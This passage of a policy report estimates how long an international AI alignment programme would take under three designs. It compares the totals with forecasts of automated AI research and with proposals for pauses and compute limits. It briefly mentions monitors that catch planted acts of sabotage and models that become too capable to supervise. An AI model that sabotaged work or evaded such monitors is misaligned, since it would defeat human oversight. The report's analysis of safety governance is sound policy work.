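| | First result | 5 months, Alignment Project | 1 year 2 months, Intelsat | 3 years 11 months, genome project from 1990 |
| Network | Agreement | 6 months, safety institutes | 2 years, assumed | 5 years, genome project |
| | Set-up | none, safety institutes | 6 months, genome project | 7 months, Alignment Project |
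| | First result | 5 months, Alignment Project | 1 year 3 months, genome sequencing | 3 years 11 months, genome project from 1990 |

The one year for set-up assumes that a treaty organisation mainly has to wait for its data centre. According to Epoch AI, a research group cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale should take twelve. The two years to a first result include time to hire new teams. The two years to agree on a network are a guess between the six months taken by the safety institutes, which pledged little money, and the five years taken by the genome project.

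The estimate of the time to a first result does not use figures from ITER or the Large Hadron Collider, because both had to wait for a new kind of machine. But if researchers have to invent their methods first, they may wait as long for a result as the genome project did for its first map, whichever programme design governments choose.

A 2023 essay, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, provides a check on the agreement times. It gives the average length of negotiations for five groups of treaties:

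| Group of agreements | Average, years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20 per cent |
| Those about security that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30 per cent |
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 3.4 | 10 per cent |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20 per cent |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 9.4 | 20 per cent |

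The weighted average is 4.5 years, close to the middle value for a treaty organisation. Without the inspection agreements, it would be 3.3 years. Both averages count from the start of formal negotiations, whereas agreement time counts from the first serious proposal. They also leave out failed negotiations. An average for agreement time would therefore be longer.

### The totals

Adding the three stages gives the time from January 2027 to a first result.

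| Design | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | 5 years 10 months, to November 2032 | 8 years 11 months, to December 2035 | 28 years 11 months, to December 2055 |
| Interim programme | 1 year 1 month, to February 2028 | 3 years 11 months, to December 2030 | 9 years 5 months, to June 2036 |
| Network | 11 months, to December 2027 | 3 years 9 months, to October 2030 | 9 years 6 months, to July 2036 |

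The short and long totals are extremes. If each stage had an independent one in three chance of taking its long value, all three would do so only one time in 27. The stages probably aren't independent, since members who quarrel over a treaty are likely to quarrel over the site too, but the middle totals are still the better guide. The long total for a treaty organisation also depends on one case, ITER. It would fall by more than ten years if the Large Hadron Collider's agreement time were used instead.

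Using the middle values, an interim programme would get its first result five years sooner than a treaty organisation. Of those 60 months, 30 come from quicker agreement, 20 from quicker set-up and 10 from using teams that already exist.

An interim programme and a network would take almost the same time, but they would probably produce different things. A network of institutes that share results can start with published models, as the safety institutes did with Llama. In an interim programme, a lead manager with a budget could negotiate for access to newer models. The programme would not need its whole budget at the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies begin with a pilot project and use its results to guide further investment.

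### A crisis, a refusal and the usual delays

Three changes to the middle totals show how sensitive they are.

| Change | Treaty organisation | Interim programme | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years 11 months | 3 years 11 months | 3 years 9 months |
| A crisis halves the agreement time | 6 years 7 months | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 9 months |
| An essential member refuses | 12 years 11 months | 7 years 11 months | 3 years 9 months, with fewer members |
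| Set-up and first result take 50 per cent longer | about 11 years | about 4 years 10 months | about 4 years 8 months |

The halving is an assumption, and may be too optimistic. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* considers a US–China agreement to regulate training runs, in a world where the public and political leaders are seriously alarmed. Even then, it estimates that reaching a signed agreement would take about four years, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight. Frightened officials would want to act fast, but they might also avoid committing themselves while they learned which measures worked.

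A crisis also does little to shorten stages that have to happen in order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that methods for checking compliance need substantial time for testing, and that there may not be enough time if work on them starts only after a catastrophe. But governments can prepare before a crisis. Forethought recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States. It argues for working out the details now in case political opinion changes suddenly.

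The estimate adds four years for a refusal because ITER's remaining partners needed that long to finish a cheaper design after the United States left. An interim programme would face a similar delay if the refusing member was supposed to manage it. The other members of a network could carry on without waiting, but they might lose access to most of the leading developers if the missing member was the United States. A programme that insists on having a particular member may never start if that member refuses.

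The 50 per cent comes from the Large Hadron Collider, which took that much longer than its 1996 schedule to get from the start of construction to first collisions. Adding it to these totals counts some delays twice, because most of the values are actual durations that already include delays. It is a fairer correction for an official plan, so a government promised first results two years after signing should expect to wait closer to three.

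### Why the goal needs a separate estimate

None of the cases shows how long it takes to solve alignment. The time they needed to reach their goals ranges from about 4 years for full-scale genome sequencing to at least 29 for ITER, and even in the slow projects, people knew what they were trying to build.

The cases can suggest when the main work would start. The middle values give July 2029 for a network, October 2029 for an interim programme and December 2033 for a treaty organisation. If an interim programme then needed the 5 years 2 months that Intelsat took to achieve global coverage, it would reach its goal in December 2034. That might be a reasonable forecast for a monitor that catches most planted acts of sabotage. Nobody has a defensible figure for a method that works on models far more capable than their supervisors, and extra members would speed up only the work that teams can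 do in parallel.

### How the totals compare with forecasts of advanced AI

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 14 months after the assumed start of talks. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. Only the short totals for an interim programme and a network end before that date, and the total for the interim programme ends just one month before it.

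The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, expects a related milestone at around the same time. Its "Automated Coder", as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it, arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simple way to forecast it:

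1. Estimate how much AI already speeds up coding at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, says 2 times.
2. Estimate the speed-up at the milestone. His figure is 20 times.
3. Assume that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings.
4. Multiply by the doubling time. At his estimate of five months, the milestone is about 21 months away, in spring 2028 if the count starts in mid-2026.

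With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait would be only 15 months. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Another of the forecasters gives the milestone only a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert on its panel said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. The dates are for AI that meets several conditions:

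- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Customers can buy it.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.
- More than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

The years also assume that the milestone happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the two medians gives a roughly 40 per cent chance of reaching it by 2050.

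OpenAI's target covers one kind of work, done inside one company under human supervision. The company could meet it in 2028 while lawyers, accountants and teachers remained better than AI at parts of their jobs until the 2040s. The two dates are related, because automated research would probably speed up progress on everything else. The panel may also be too cautious. When it met in April and May 2026, its median expert expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This means that AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

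The deadline for alignment is when companies start relying on models that people can no longer check, and neither date marks it exactly. The earlier date is probably closer, because a model that does its own research could become hard to supervise long before it can do every office job. All three middle totals are too late for a 2028 deadline, but if the deadline is 2047, even a treaty organisation would get its first result more than ten years early.

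### The chance of finishing in time

The programme's length and the deadline are both uncertain, so it makes more sense to estimate the probability that the programme finishes before the deadline. Suppose the programme is equally likely to take 3, 6 or 12 years to produce what developers need.

| Time needed | Chance of needing it | Chance that the deadline falls later | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
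| 3 years | 1/3 | 70 per cent | 23.3 per cent |
| 6 years | 1/3 | 50 per cent | 16.7 per cent |
| 12 years | 1/3 | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Total | | | 50 per cent |

The programme has a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time. If a quicker design changed the chances of needing 3, 6 and 12 years to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the chance of finishing in time would rise to about 57 per cent. The inputs are invented, but they show why speed helps even when nobody knows the deadline.

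This calculation assumes that the programme's length and the deadline are independent, which is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, so the same progress that brings the deadline closer could shorten the programme. But it also says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace, and faster progress could give the programme models that are harder to align. The programme can also affect the deadline, because some alignment methods make models more useful and so speed up their development. An accident could affect both, by hurrying governments into an agreement and persuading companies to slow down.

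Depending on these connections, the same inputs could give a true probability of finishing in time anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. It would be 70 per cent if the programme was slow mainly when the deadline came within three years, since even a quick programme would miss that deadline. It would be 30 per cent if the programme finished in time only when it had more than twelve years. A government therefore needs to ask how fast the programme would go if AI were advancing quickly, since that is when the deadline would be close.

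### Moving the deadline instead

Governments could also try to postpone the deadline by limiting AI development. The most detailed proposal is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has these main rules:

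- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, the same cap that MAGIC's authors suggested. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> requires approval and monitoring.
- Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- Members ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

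The research ban is included because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce an ability that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. A cap alone would therefore delay the deadline for only a limited time.

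The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a record of several years of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods worked. The agreement would give an alignment programme more time, but whether it ended well would depend on that programme's results.

If limits raised the chances in the probability example from 70, 50 and 30 per cent to 85, 75 and 60, the programme would have about a 73 per cent chance of finishing in time. That assumes the limits are in place. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* gives only about a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China would seriously negotiate, even after widespread alarm and a strong campaign. If we generously use that figure as the chance of getting limits in time, the programme's overall chance of finishing in time is about 59 per cent.

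Negotiations could easily run past the deadline. If talks opened in January 2027 and took the four years expected in the essay, limits would arrive in 2031, well after OpenAI's target date. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They suggest starting with a joint declaration and shared information, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and only then setting binding limits.

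Another answer is to pause first and negotiate afterwards, an approach that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends and calls Plan A. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action and in 2040 with it. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* has the United States and China begin by declaring their computing power and temporarily stopping all new training, then negotiate at length over the rules for resuming. Even a quick pause needs preparation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, acknowledged in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan's audience might well not listen.

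A pause may also be hard to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps growing. That growth lets a country that cheats catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In the main example, a secret project would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the pause is worth to the countries. The figures come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism is plausible.

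In Gan's model, the pause lengthens to 25.5 months if both countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring would by itself extend it to 31.8 months. A joint alignment programme could supply some of that research. If governments signed both agreements on the same day, an interim programme or a network would get its first result after 21 months on the middle values, too late for the basic pause but within the extended one. A treaty organisation would need 51 months. Plan A includes a five-year pause from 2035, about twice as long as the longest in Gan's model.

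Narrow limits could also fail because work shifts to whatever they still allow. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power its researchers used for one type of training on those models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models then took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A treaty that restricted only the largest training runs might have a similar effect, though some of the chips and researchers could go to alignment research if a funded programme was ready to use them.

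Finally, governments can end a delay quickly. Finke examined eight earlier agreements and agreement systems on weapons and the environment, and found that none set out conditions for ending once it had succeeded. He recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. He would also let a country withdraw in an emergency with four months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing country give up its large chip clusters. Under either rule, a programme that was counting on ten more years could be left with a year or less.
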